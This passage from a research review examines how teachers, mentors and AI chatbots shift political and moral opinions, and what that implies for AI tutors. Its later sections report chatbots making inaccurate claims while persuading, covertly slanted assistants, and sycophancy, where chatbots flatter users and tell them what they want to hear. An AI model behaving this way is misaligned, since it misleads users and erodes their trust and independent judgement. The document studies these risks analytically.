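The results were less clear for some smaller groups. For students who arrived as moderates, the estimated rise of 2.6 points was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the humanities and social sciences, students who had more Democratic instructors were slightly more likely to become Republicans. This effect, which looks like backlash, mostly disappeared when the researchers included advanced courses.

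Teachers can also influence students' political views without changing their party membership. The curriculum reforms in Taiwan changed how students saw their own nationality but not which parties they supported, and a professor could likewise change a student's mind about rent control without changing her party registration. The study rules out all but a tiny effect on party membership, but it provides much weaker evidence about opinions on particular issues.

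One reason for the null result may be that Democratic instructors and their colleagues teach much the same material. Baum and colleagues searched 435,000 course descriptions for phrases about race, gender, climate change and other topics associated with the left. Within a given course, whether the instructor was a Democrat made almost no difference to the description or the assigned books. The researchers couldn't observe how instructors talked about these topics in class, but any differences there had no visible effect on students' party membership.

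Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer (2025), in *Changing Minds*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Using surveys of roughly 300,000 students at 477 American colleges, they compared students who started with similar views and intended majors. Students of the humanities and social sciences graduated about 0.09 SD to the left of comparable students in the natural sciences, while students of economics and business graduated about 0.14 SD to the right. Students whose department's faculty were one SD more liberal moved 0.08 SD further left in the humanities and 0.07 SD further left in the social sciences. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer conclude that teaching is the main cause.

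Both studies could be right. A department full of liberals may offer different courses and assign different reading from a more conservative one. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer count all of this as faculty influence, whereas Baum and colleagues hold the course constant and vary only who teaches it. The shifts in students' opinions also suggest that subject matter was responsible. Economics and business students moved right mainly on taxes and healthcare, while humanities and social science students moved left mainly on race and LGBTQ issues.

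*Changing Minds* is weaker evidence of causation, though, because students choose their majors, and two students with the same views at eighteen might have diverged whatever they studied. As a check, Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer looked at colleges that suddenly added places in business and economics. Enrolment in those subjects rose by about 4 percentage points, and the average graduate's ideology moved 0.05 SD to the right. If the extra students accounted for all of that shift, they would have had to move by more than 1 SD on average, which is implausible. Something else must have changed at those colleges too, and the researchers acknowledge that the expansions may have affected other students' coursework.

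The two studies also report conflicting findings about classmates. Baum and colleagues find that a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of liberal classmates made students 0.5 percentage points more likely to become Democrats. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer find no effect when the mix of students in a programme changes. The effects are clearer among roommates and friends, who see far more of each other than classmates do. In research that Baum and colleagues cite, the political views of randomly assigned first-year roommates grew more alike, and friendships formed early in college narrowed ideological gaps by 40% of a standard deviation.

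The result for professors may not hold for younger pupils. The students were adults at a selective university, and most of those with known views were already liberal when they arrived, which left less room to move them left. They had many instructors with differing politics, usually for one term each. A seven-year-old can't drop a class and may spend all day with the same teacher for a year.

### What schoolteachers do

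No study of the same quality appears to exist for schoolteachers' party politics, and the surveys that people usually cite instead have much weaker designs. In *Bridging the Divide over Critical Race Theory in America’s Classrooms*, Kisida, Ritter and colleagues (2025) asked 850 American high school students how much various sources influenced their political beliefs. Only 17% called teachers very influential, and another 31% called them somewhat influential. By comparison, 43% called parents and family very influential, 37% social media and 30% friends.

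These answers show whom students credit with their beliefs, but people are not good at knowing where their opinions came from. Young Taiwanese whose sense of identity changed with a new textbook might well have credited their families. A student is also more likely to notice a teacher who argues for a candidate than one who always describes strikes from the employer's side.

It is hard to tell from the same survey whether what students hear in class changes what they believe. More than a third said their teachers often claimed that America is a fundamentally racist nation, and about 46% believed it themselves. In an interview for Schwartz's *This Is How ‘Woke’ Schools Really Are* (2025), Ritter pointed out that a good civics teacher might have presented the claim for the class to investigate. Local opinion could also explain part of the match between teachers and students. Ritter, Kisida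 and Anglum find that what students hear in class probably mirrors the preferences of the surrounding community, so a student in a liberal town may hear the same view from her teacher, her parents and her neighbours. The education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy observed high school classes discussing political issues and interviewed the students, but their study has the same problem because the students were not randomly assigned to teachers.

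Causal studies of schools measure influences other than teachers. *The Long-Run Effects of School Racial Diversity on Political Identity* followed children in an American district that redrew its school boundaries, which sent neighbours to different schools. White children sent to schools with more minority pupils were about 12% less likely to register as Republicans as adults. The former pupils were by then 29 on average, so something about a childhood school can affect party loyalty many years later. The paper attributes the effect to contact with classmates and does not estimate what the teachers contributed.

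In Austria, some apprentices spend a term at school while others in the same grade and trade are at work. *Does Schooling Affect Political Attitudes?* (Stelzeneder, 2023) used this arrangement to measure the effect of ten weeks of school. The apprentices became more interested in politics, but their intention to vote did not rise significantly.

There is slight evidence that a schoolteacher's private attitudes can matter. The economists who ran the trial described next reviewed what makes gender attitudes more equal, and they cite Michela Carlana's work on pupils whose teachers hold weaker gender stereotypes. A teacher can act on a stereotype dozens of times a day, when choosing whom to call on or praise, but has far fewer occasions to act on a party preference.

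### Twenty hours of lessons on gender

Most teachers do not try to pass on their political opinions, but in the Indian state of Haryana, the nonprofit Breakthrough set out to change students' views, with the state government's permission. It wanted teenagers to reject the idea that girls should have less education, less freedom and fewer jobs than boys. Breakthrough ran its classes in 150 schools chosen at random from 314 government secondary schools, and about 14,000 students took part in the research.

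The programme had 27 sessions of 45 minutes, about 20 hours in total, over two and a half school years. Students started in grade 7 or 8. A facilitator from Breakthrough visited roughly every three weeks to lead a discussion. In one session, students worked in groups to list which chores men and women did in their homes. When the lists showed that women did most of the work, the facilitator asked why, and whether this was fair. The class also discussed why women cook at home while men hold the higher-status job of cooking in restaurants. The facilitators did not pretend to be neutral, and they told students to talk to their families about what they were learning.

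In *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2022) found that three and a half months after the last session, the programme had made students' attitudes more favourable to equality by 0.18 SD, converting 16% of the regressive attitudes they would otherwise have held. Two years after the programme ended, the effect was still 0.16 SD. Breakthrough had meanwhile given younger students in 59 of the schools an extra module, but this averaged only about two more sessions per participant and probably can't account for much of the persistence.

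Students who have sat through 27 sessions on equality know which answers the organisers want, and may give them without believing them. To test for this, Dhar and colleagues had asked students at the start whether they were never jealous and always listened well. Students who say yes to enough questions like these are probably trying to look good. These students expressed more support for equality in both groups of schools, but the programme's effect on them was about the same size as its effect on everyone else. This makes it less likely that students were only being polite to the interviewers, though the test can't detect those who learned the approved answers and don't otherwise care about looking good.

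The evidence on behaviour is mixed. An index of self-reported behaviour improved by 0.20 to 0.23 SD, and boys said they did more housework, but girls did not say they did less. Dhar and colleagues point out that a boy can start washing dishes on his own, while a girl needs someone else's agreement to stop. They found only weak signs of an effect on observed actions, such as applying for a college scholarship or signing a petition against dowries. An eight-year follow-up, *Reshaping gender attitudes in India through schools*, surveyed the participants at an average age of 20 and found no effect on young women's education or employment.

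Twenty hours of discussion changed what teenagers said about a value for at least two years, and the effect was as large as most of those from China's three-year politics course. The lessons also went against the surrounding culture, since Haryana has the most male-skewed child sex ratio of any Indian state. Dhar and colleagues found no evidence that the effect depended on the parents' attitudes.

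Other schools may not get the same result. Breakthrough hired only 15 facilitators and chose them partly for a lively teaching style. According to J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, more than 6,250 schools in the Indian state of Punjab were using the curriculum as of 2025. When Dhar and colleagues wrote, the plan was for ordinary social studies and moral science teachers to teach it there.

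### A mentor for a year

An AI tutor talks to one child at a time, so a mentor is a closer human parallel than a classroom teacher. The German programme Balu und Du ("Baloo and You") pairs primary school children with volunteers aged 18 to 30, mostly university students. They meet about one afternoon a week to cook, do crafts, visit a zoo or just talk, and the programme has no lessons on values.

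*The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018) studied 590 families in Bonn and Cologne who had a low income, less education or a single parent. The children were mostly seven or eight years old. The researchers offered a mentor to 212 of them, chosen at random, and compared these children with the other 378. Mentors and children met about 23 times on average, for a total of about 92 hours.

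The outcome was prosociality, a combined measure of generosity, trust and consideration for others. To measure generosity, interviewers gave each child tokens that could buy toys and asked how many the child wanted to share with a child they would never meet. The tokens given away did buy toys for other children. Children also rated statements such as "One can trust other people", and their mothers rated how considerate they were. The interviewers did not know which children had been offered a mentor. The mentors did not know what the researchers would measure, so they couldn't coach the children.

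Shortly after the mentoring year, the children who had been offered a mentor scored 0.27 SD higher than the others. Two years later the gap was still 0.22 SD. These figures understate the effect of having a mentor, because a quarter of the families who were offered one never got one. Among children who were paired with a mentor, the effect was about 0.40 SD. Generosity and trust both rose, but the improvement in the mothers' ratings was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

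The programme also seems to have made children more honest. In *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty*, Abeler, Falk and Kosse (2025) tested the children about four years after it ended, in an experiment where they could gain by misreporting something only they knew. In the control group 58% cheated, compared with 44% of the children who had been offered a mentor, a difference of about 0.28 SD.

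Kosse and colleagues attribute about 40% of the effect on prosociality to the mentor's example and another 20% to more time spent on activities such as conversation and games. The volunteer mentors were unusually generous, scoring more than one standard deviation above the children's mothers. Children whose mothers scored low gained the most. The programme had no effect on patience or willingness to take risks, traits on which mentors and mothers hardly differed. This fits the idea that children copy an adult they spend time with, and that the copying shows only where that adult differs from the people at home. But the researchers randomised which children got a mentor, not what kind of mentor they got, so the percentages depend on a statistical model and are much less certain than the overall effect.

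Mentors are an imperfect comparison for AI tutors. A mentor, unlike a program, gives up free afternoons for a child who isn't a relative, and the child can see that generosity. The mentors also did things with the children that no AI tutor can do. None of the outcomes was political. Most parents want their children to be generous and honest, so the trial can't show whether a child would copy a mentor's views on a disputed subject like immigration.

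### Private views, content or relationship?

Of these influences, an instructor's private views have the weakest evidence. Among students taking the same course, a professor's party made almost no difference to the party they joined. Carlana's work is a reason not to assume the same for every attitude or for young children.

The best-supported way that teachers pass on values is through the content they teach. Students' views moved on the subjects that their major covered, and in Haryana they moved on the subject of the sessions. The Haryana effect did not need a close relationship, because each facilitator covered about ten schools and saw a class only once every three weeks. Per hour, it was larger than the effect of having a mentor, at 0.009 SD (0.18 SD over 20 hours) compared with about 0.004 SD (0.40 SD over 92 hours). The two effects are on different values in children of different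 ages, so the comparison can't show that lessons are twice as powerful as mentors. It does show that a few hours of explicit teaching can have a considerable effect.

A sustained relationship can change values without any explicit teaching, and in Germany the change lasted for years. Such a relationship may matter most for habits such as sharing and honesty, which children can watch an adult practise. For political opinions, the closest evidence comes from college roommates and friends, who influence each other as equals.

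An AI tutor's default slant is more of a concern than a professor's private politics because the tutor composes its explanations itself, so its slant can become part of the content. Professors work from a syllabus, often with a set textbook, and the Democrats in Baum and colleagues' study covered nearly the same topics as everyone else. A tutor that someone has set up to promote a view would be closer to the Haryana programme, although its students would not argue about housework with classmates, as those in Haryana did. Those discussions may account for some of the programme's effect, and the trial did not test the same 20 hours with each student alone.

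## How far do conversations with AI move adults' opinions?

Experiments with chatbots give more direct evidence about AI tutors than studies of textbooks, teachers and mentors do, though the participants are mostly adults. Some of the effects are large. British adults who talked for about nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them moved roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale towards its side of a political question. More than half of that shift had disappeared a month later. Chatbots that were not instructed to persuade had much smaller effects.

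### Nine minutes on one political issue

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about a political issue, discussed the issue with a chatbot, and then rated the statements again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for a position they had chosen in advance. The three experiments used 19 language models and 707 positions, balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

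On average across versions of the experiment, people who talked to the chatbot ended up 9.4 points closer to its position than a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the difference was 15.2 points. If the standard deviation (SD) of answers on such a scale is 25 to 30 points, 9.4 points is between 0.3 and 0.4 SD, or about twice the effect of China's new politics textbooks on most questions. But the British participants answered within minutes of the conversation, while the Chinese students answered months or years after last using the textbook.

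Written arguments alone produced much of the effect. In the accepted version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that reading a 200-word message moved participants by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved participants about 3 points more, so the messages were about two thirds as effective as the conversations. In American experiments, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025) did not find that interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

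The choice of model also mattered. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and its August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two are probably the same size. The difference comes from post-training, the later stage in which a lab turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds only about 1.6 points. A lab's routine update could therefore make a tutor more persuasive without the tutoring company deciding anything.

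Making a model more persuasive was fairly easy. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

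### Facts, accurate and otherwise

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight strategies. These included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigns in which the canvasser asks about people's experiences and listens without judging. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction.

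Across the strategies, each additional claim that a fact-checker could test was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, so something else about those replies could be partly responsible. One of the election experiments described below, conducted in Canada, provides more direct evidence. A chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts, and by 2.5 points when it was instructed to avoid them.

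Many of the AIs' claims were inaccurate. Overall, 81% of the claims in the British conversations were more accurate than not, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals. But when told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

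False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims in a few minutes.

This finding raises a concern about AI tutors because supplying relevant facts is a large part of teaching. A tutor explaining the causes of a strike is already using the most persuasive of the eight strategies, even if nobody intends it to persuade. A tutor like Khanmigo, which mostly asks questions, would make fewer factual claims.

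### Elections and ballot questions

People were harder to move when the subject was a famous politician. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) describe experiments they ran before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

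In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The largest shift came from people who favoured the other candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the American experiments, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads.

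The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. Canadians who had talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who had talked to one supporting Poilievre. The chatbots pushed the two groups in opposite directions, so this gap overstates the effect of either one alone. Carney's support rose by about 5 points from before the conversation to after it among people who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot.

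In Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. The most likely reason is that most voters had heard far less about psychedelics policy than about Trump. Americans had spent nine years forming a view of him, so three rounds of messages could do little to change it.

The chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The fact-checker was again an AI model, and it seems to have marked some passages down for being one-sided as well as for being wrong. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's openness and respect for the law, largely because it was subjective. A biased account made entirely of true statements, like either version of the Seattle strike, could mislead readers and still score much better.

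### What remains after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again one month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. The initial shift was about 9 points, so between 3 and 4 points remained. That is a lot for a single conversation that most people had probably stopped thinking about.

The usual summary of the evidence from the American election, that about a third of the effect lasted a month, is too strong. Lin and colleagues reached that figure by checking whether people who had changed more during the conversation were still further from their starting point at the follow-up. This method assumes that changes caused by the chatbot last as well as changes from any other cause. A simpler method is to compare people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot with those who talked to the pro-Trump one. At the follow-up,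 the difference in their candidate preference was 26% of its original size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't prove that the effect vanished, because a quarter of an effect of 2 or 3 points is hard to detect and about 16% of participants had dropped out. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, but the pro-Trump chatbot had no lasting effect on intentions to vote for Trump.

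Newer research gives no more reason to expect lasting effects. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one conversation with a chatbot that defied partisan expectations reduced polarization at first, but the effect was gone at a later follow-up. The researchers expect lasting change to take repeated conversations. The longitudinal part of *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), which began in May 2026, also gives each person only one conversation. Democrats either talk for five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican or debate whether cats are better than dogs.

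The effects of school programmes seem to last much longer. The gender lessons in Haryana kept nearly 90% of their effect for two years, while the best chatbot result kept about 40% after a month. A nine-minute conversation lacks the repetition of those lessons, and a child who used a slanted tutor every week would be somewhere in between.

### Does it help to know the person?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a chatbot persuades better when it has information about the person it is talking to. They tried three kinds of personalization. In the simplest, the chatbot's instructions included the person's first rating and their written explanation of it. The other two also used nine facts such as age, gender and party, either to train the chatbot or to train a second model that chose its replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no version added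 more than 1 point.

Other results on personalization are less consistent. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that removing personalization had no clear effect on which candidate people chose, but made one chatbot less effective at making its candidate's supporters more likely to vote. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponents, in an experiment cited in the Hong Kong study discussed below.

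The British result is still the best estimate because the sample was so large and the researchers tried several methods. The effect of personalization is probably small because every conversation is personal to some extent. A chatbot without any background information can still read a person's objection and answer it. Knowing in advance that someone is a 45-year-old Labour voter adds little once she has explained what bothers her about the policy.

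This is only partly reassuring about tutors. In three years of homework help, a tutor could learn much more about a child than nine facts and a short written explanation, including which arguments she finds convincing and when she gives up on a disagreement. None of these experiments tested that kind of knowledge. The British chatbots also all used personal information to move people towards an assigned position, but a personalized system could instead use it to tell people what they want to hear.

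### When the chatbot only answers questions

Children will usually ask a tutor for information rather than a debate, so the strike experiment by Shu and colleagues is closer to ordinary homework than any of the persuasion experiments, although participants read finished summaries instead of talking to the chatbot. The researchers produced the default summaries by telling GPT-4o to act as a "historian and teacher", much as a developer might set up a simple tutor. Participants then answered questions about strikes and about using school curricula to promote social justice, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

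| Summary that participants read | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, told to frame events in a liberal way | 3.67 | 0.28 SD |
| GPT-4o, told to frame events in a conservative way | 3.36 | −0.13 SD |

The default summaries made readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did. The effect was half that of the deliberately liberal summaries and about as large as many of the effects of China's textbooks, though the researchers measured it immediately. The result is also fragile, because the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately, and a further statistical test gave moderate evidence of no effect in each. A small effect is hard to detect in small groups, but a robust one would have shown up more clearly.

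Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's account left readers with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did, but it can't show which account was fairer. A later section covers how far models lean in general.

The researchers chose little-known events. In an interview for Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), Karell said he had half expected to find no effect, and summaries of a familiar event such as the September 11 attacks probably would not have had one. Most of the history children study is new to them.

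Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) let people ask the questions themselves in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, the experiment mentioned earlier in which a few lines of instructions made a model partisan. The 299 American participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, did not know that their assistant might be biased. In one task they used it to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. About 80% began by asking what the subject was, as a student might.

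Participants mostly moved towards the assistant's side, even when that side opposed their own party. In a second task, they played a mayor dividing up a budget and asked the assistant for feedback. Democrats with a conservative assistant took 5.7 points of the budget away from education and gave 5.5 points more to veterans. Republicans with a liberal assistant took 6.6 points away from public safety. The liberal, conservative and neutral assistants used similar persuasive techniques and differed mainly in which aspects of a subject they brought up, such as fairness or security.

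Even the neutral assistant shifted opinions, which the researchers had not planned. After talking to it, people from both parties became more favourable to the two policies that liberals usually support, so much that the liberal assistant could not raise support further. The neutral assistant may have had a liberal slant by default, or people may simply have liked the policies once they understood them.

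### Noticing the bias

Slightly more than half of the people who had a biased assistant noticed the bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing protected them, but only about 100 people noticed, which is too few to detect a moderate benefit. Those people may also have differed in other ways from those who did not notice. People who said they knew more about AI than average were less affected in some comparisons, but this result has the same weaknesses.

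An experiment that randomly assigned warnings of bias had more encouraging results. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, alongside a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. ChatGPT then tried to talk participants out of their belief. The warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and people who had read it wrote longer messages and argued more.

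In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a more general warning before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot also gave participants some protection. Being warned may therefore work better than noticing the bias alone, perhaps because it prepares people to argue from the first message.

But nearly three quarters of the effect remained even with the strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. The warning also made people less willing to give up views that most economists think are wrong. A school that taught children to distrust their tutor on political subjects could expect them to be somewhat less influenced by its slant, but also to learn somewhat less from it when it was right.

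### Moral judgments in Hong Kong

Much less evidence exists on moral beliefs. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 adults in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, to rate how immoral eight acts were from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked to a text chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again.

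In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for example by pointing to the pressure the person was under, and for a stricter view if the rating was below 5, by pointing to the harm done. It was instructed to ask for the participant's reasons, end each turn with a question and never reveal which way it was pushing. Many AI tutors teach in a similar way. In the other four rounds, it chatted about a harmless subject such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the acts again.

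| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Discussed something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Regression to the mean could account for some or all of the change in moral judgments that these figures still show two weeks after a five-minute conversation. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway. Suppose a woman's settled view of the manager is a 6, but her answer on any given day could be anything from 4 to 8. If she happens to answer 8, the chatbot argues for leniency. Two weeks later she will probably give an answer nearer 6, whatever the chatbot said, and the drop will look like persuasion. If she happens to answer 4, the chatbot argues for strictness,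 and her later rise will look like persuasion too.

The study's overall measure of persuasion does not correct for drift towards the middle of the scale. In the moral conversations, Teng and colleagues counted any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, so drift raised the score whether people started at the high end or the low end. In the control conversations, they counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so the drift largely cancelled out.

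The researchers checked for regression to the mean by dividing the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Just after the conversation, neither set had changed significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had moved further than the control ratings in both directions. The evidence for this difference was good for stricter judgments (p = 0.008) and borderline for more lenient ones (p = 0.045). Regression to the mean therefore can't explain most of the immediate change. However, the control conversations were about an unrelated topic, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the act for five minutes, which people would also have done in a neutral discussion of it.

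The check is much less convincing for the two-week result. Teng and colleagues compared ratings just after the conversation with ratings two weeks later. Control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly over that time, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings the chatbot had lowered did not change significantly, and they conclude that the persuasion lasted independently of regression. But if the control ratings fell and the others stayed the same, the gap between them narrowed, as it would if the chatbot's effect were fading.

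A better test, which the researchers did not run, would compare the ratings that the chatbot had lowered with control ratings that started equally high, two weeks later. In the lenient rounds, ratings finished 0.67 points below where they began. If high control ratings fell by 0.4 points over the same two weeks, for example, the chatbot's lasting effect would be less than 0.3 points. The rise of about 1.5 points towards stricter views is harder to explain away, but it comes from only 26 people. The abstract also reports that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, although ratings just after the conversation and at the follow-up did not differ significantly.

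Randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for strictness or leniency, regardless of the first rating, would be a simple way to settle the matter. Until someone does this, the study is reasonable evidence that a chatbot can change a moral judgment for a few minutes, but only weak evidence that the change lasts. The effect was also narrow, as ratings of how much punishment a person deserved for the same acts changed only slightly and inconsistently.

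### Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It happens partly because labs train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to be told that they are right. A sycophantic tutor might praise a weak essay because the child seems proud of it. It might also tell a child who dislikes unions that the workers in a strike were reckless, and tell her classmate who supports unions that the same workers were brave.

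*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested the effects of biased content and a flattering tone separately. Participants used an AI search tool to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The tool gave information for or against ranked-choice voting, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. Biased information strongly affected participants' attitudes, and the flattering tone had a separate, smaller effect.

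Sycophancy about facts could do more harm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) use a mathematical model of an AI adviser with two objectives, to be accurate and to please the person it advises. For example, a tenant might hope that rent control works but doubt it, which gives the adviser an incentive to overstate the evidence that it works. If she expects flattery, she can discount the answer, but then she learns little even when the good news is true. If she doesn't expect flattery, she believes the answer, and her beliefs drift towards her hopes. Egorov and Sonin conclude that many users who don't expect flattery would become more polarized.

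In their model, the distortion matters most when what people want to be true differs from what they believe. If someone already believes what she hopes is true, the adviser has little reason to distort anything. This is a theory about how such an adviser would act, and no one has yet shown that real chatbots behave this way.

Personalization could make sycophancy worse, because a system that remembers a user's views can tailor its answers to please her. The British experiments found a small gain from personalization, but they didn't test this risk because their chatbots were meant to change people's minds. The effect would also be hard to detect. A tutor with one fixed slant moves all its students in the same direction, so a survey can detect the change in their average opinion. A sycophantic tutor would move left-leaning students left and right-leaning students right, so the average might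 not change even as the two groups grew apart.

One small experiment suggests that people respond better to arguments that fit their values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 American adults discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one framed them to favour cuts and another to favour increases. On average, people moved in the direction of the framing. But about a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts became more attached to their original position, as did more than half of liberals who talked to the one favouring increases.

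This looks like backlash, and it conflicts with Coppock's argument that people of all sorts move the same way. In far larger experiments on AI persuasion, people who disagreed with the chatbot at the start moved towards its position on average. Wise and colleagues' study was exploratory and covered one issue, and 178 of its 514 recruits did not finish or did not meet the requirements. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave, those who stayed may not be typical.

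### From a paid survey to daily use

Almost everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer who had agreed to discuss a subject someone else had chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with an AI. This is a good reason to expect smaller effects from a news app or a campaign website. The reason is weaker for a tutor, because a child with homework to finish can't easily close the window. But homework rarely involves a tutor arguing for one side of a political question for nine minutes.

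The experiments also measured attitudes only on the topic discussed, usually right after the conversation. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered to match. A person whose view of one housing policy moved 9 points has not necessarily changed her wider politics.

In most of the experiments, participants heard only one side, at length, while the control group heard neither. The election experiments had chatbots on both sides, but each participant talked to only one. As Vargiu and Nai point out, people outside an experiment meet many competing messages and can ignore the ones they dislike. A child with a slanted tutor would also hear from parents, friends and teachers, some of whom would disagree with it.

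The models tested in these studies are now old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), one of the more recent comparisons, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 in August 2025, and labs have since released much stronger models. If the British estimates still hold, greater size alone would move opinions only a point or two more, but new post-training methods could add more than that.

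The most serious gap is the lack of evidence on months of use. None of these experiments followed people who talked regularly to a slanted chatbot, so no one knows whether a tenth conversation changes a person's opinion as much as the first. Later conversations might have less effect because the person has already heard the best arguments, or more effect if each one renews the last one's influence before it fades. The effect might also grow if people come to trust a chatbot because it has been right about other subjects, such as algebra.

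## Are children easier to influence than adults?

A nine-minute conversation shifted British adults' views by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, but we can't assume it would have the same effect on a ten-year-old. In one small experiment, children went along with robots that adults ignored. Children also have fewer political opinions to defend. However, a view formed at ten may not last until twenty, and most children live with parents who started teaching them years before any tutor did.

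How much a message influences a child at the time is a different question from how much of that influence remains when she is old enough to vote. Researchers have studied the immediate effect mostly with machines and the lasting effect mostly with political surveys, and few studies cover both.

### When political views settle

The usual argument that young people are easier to influence is the impressionable years hypothesis, the idea that attitudes are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become harder to change and stay that way. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested it in 1989, using surveys in which the same American adults answered questions more than once between the 1950s and 1980. The youngest adults changed their political attitudes most, and the rate of change dropped soon after that age instead of declining slowly over a lifetime.

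Krosnick and Alwin had no children in their data, so their finding is limited evidence about the influence of AI tutors. The period of openness they identified comes when most people are leaving school and losing access to any tutor it provided. Children might be even more open to influence, or they might mostly ignore politics.

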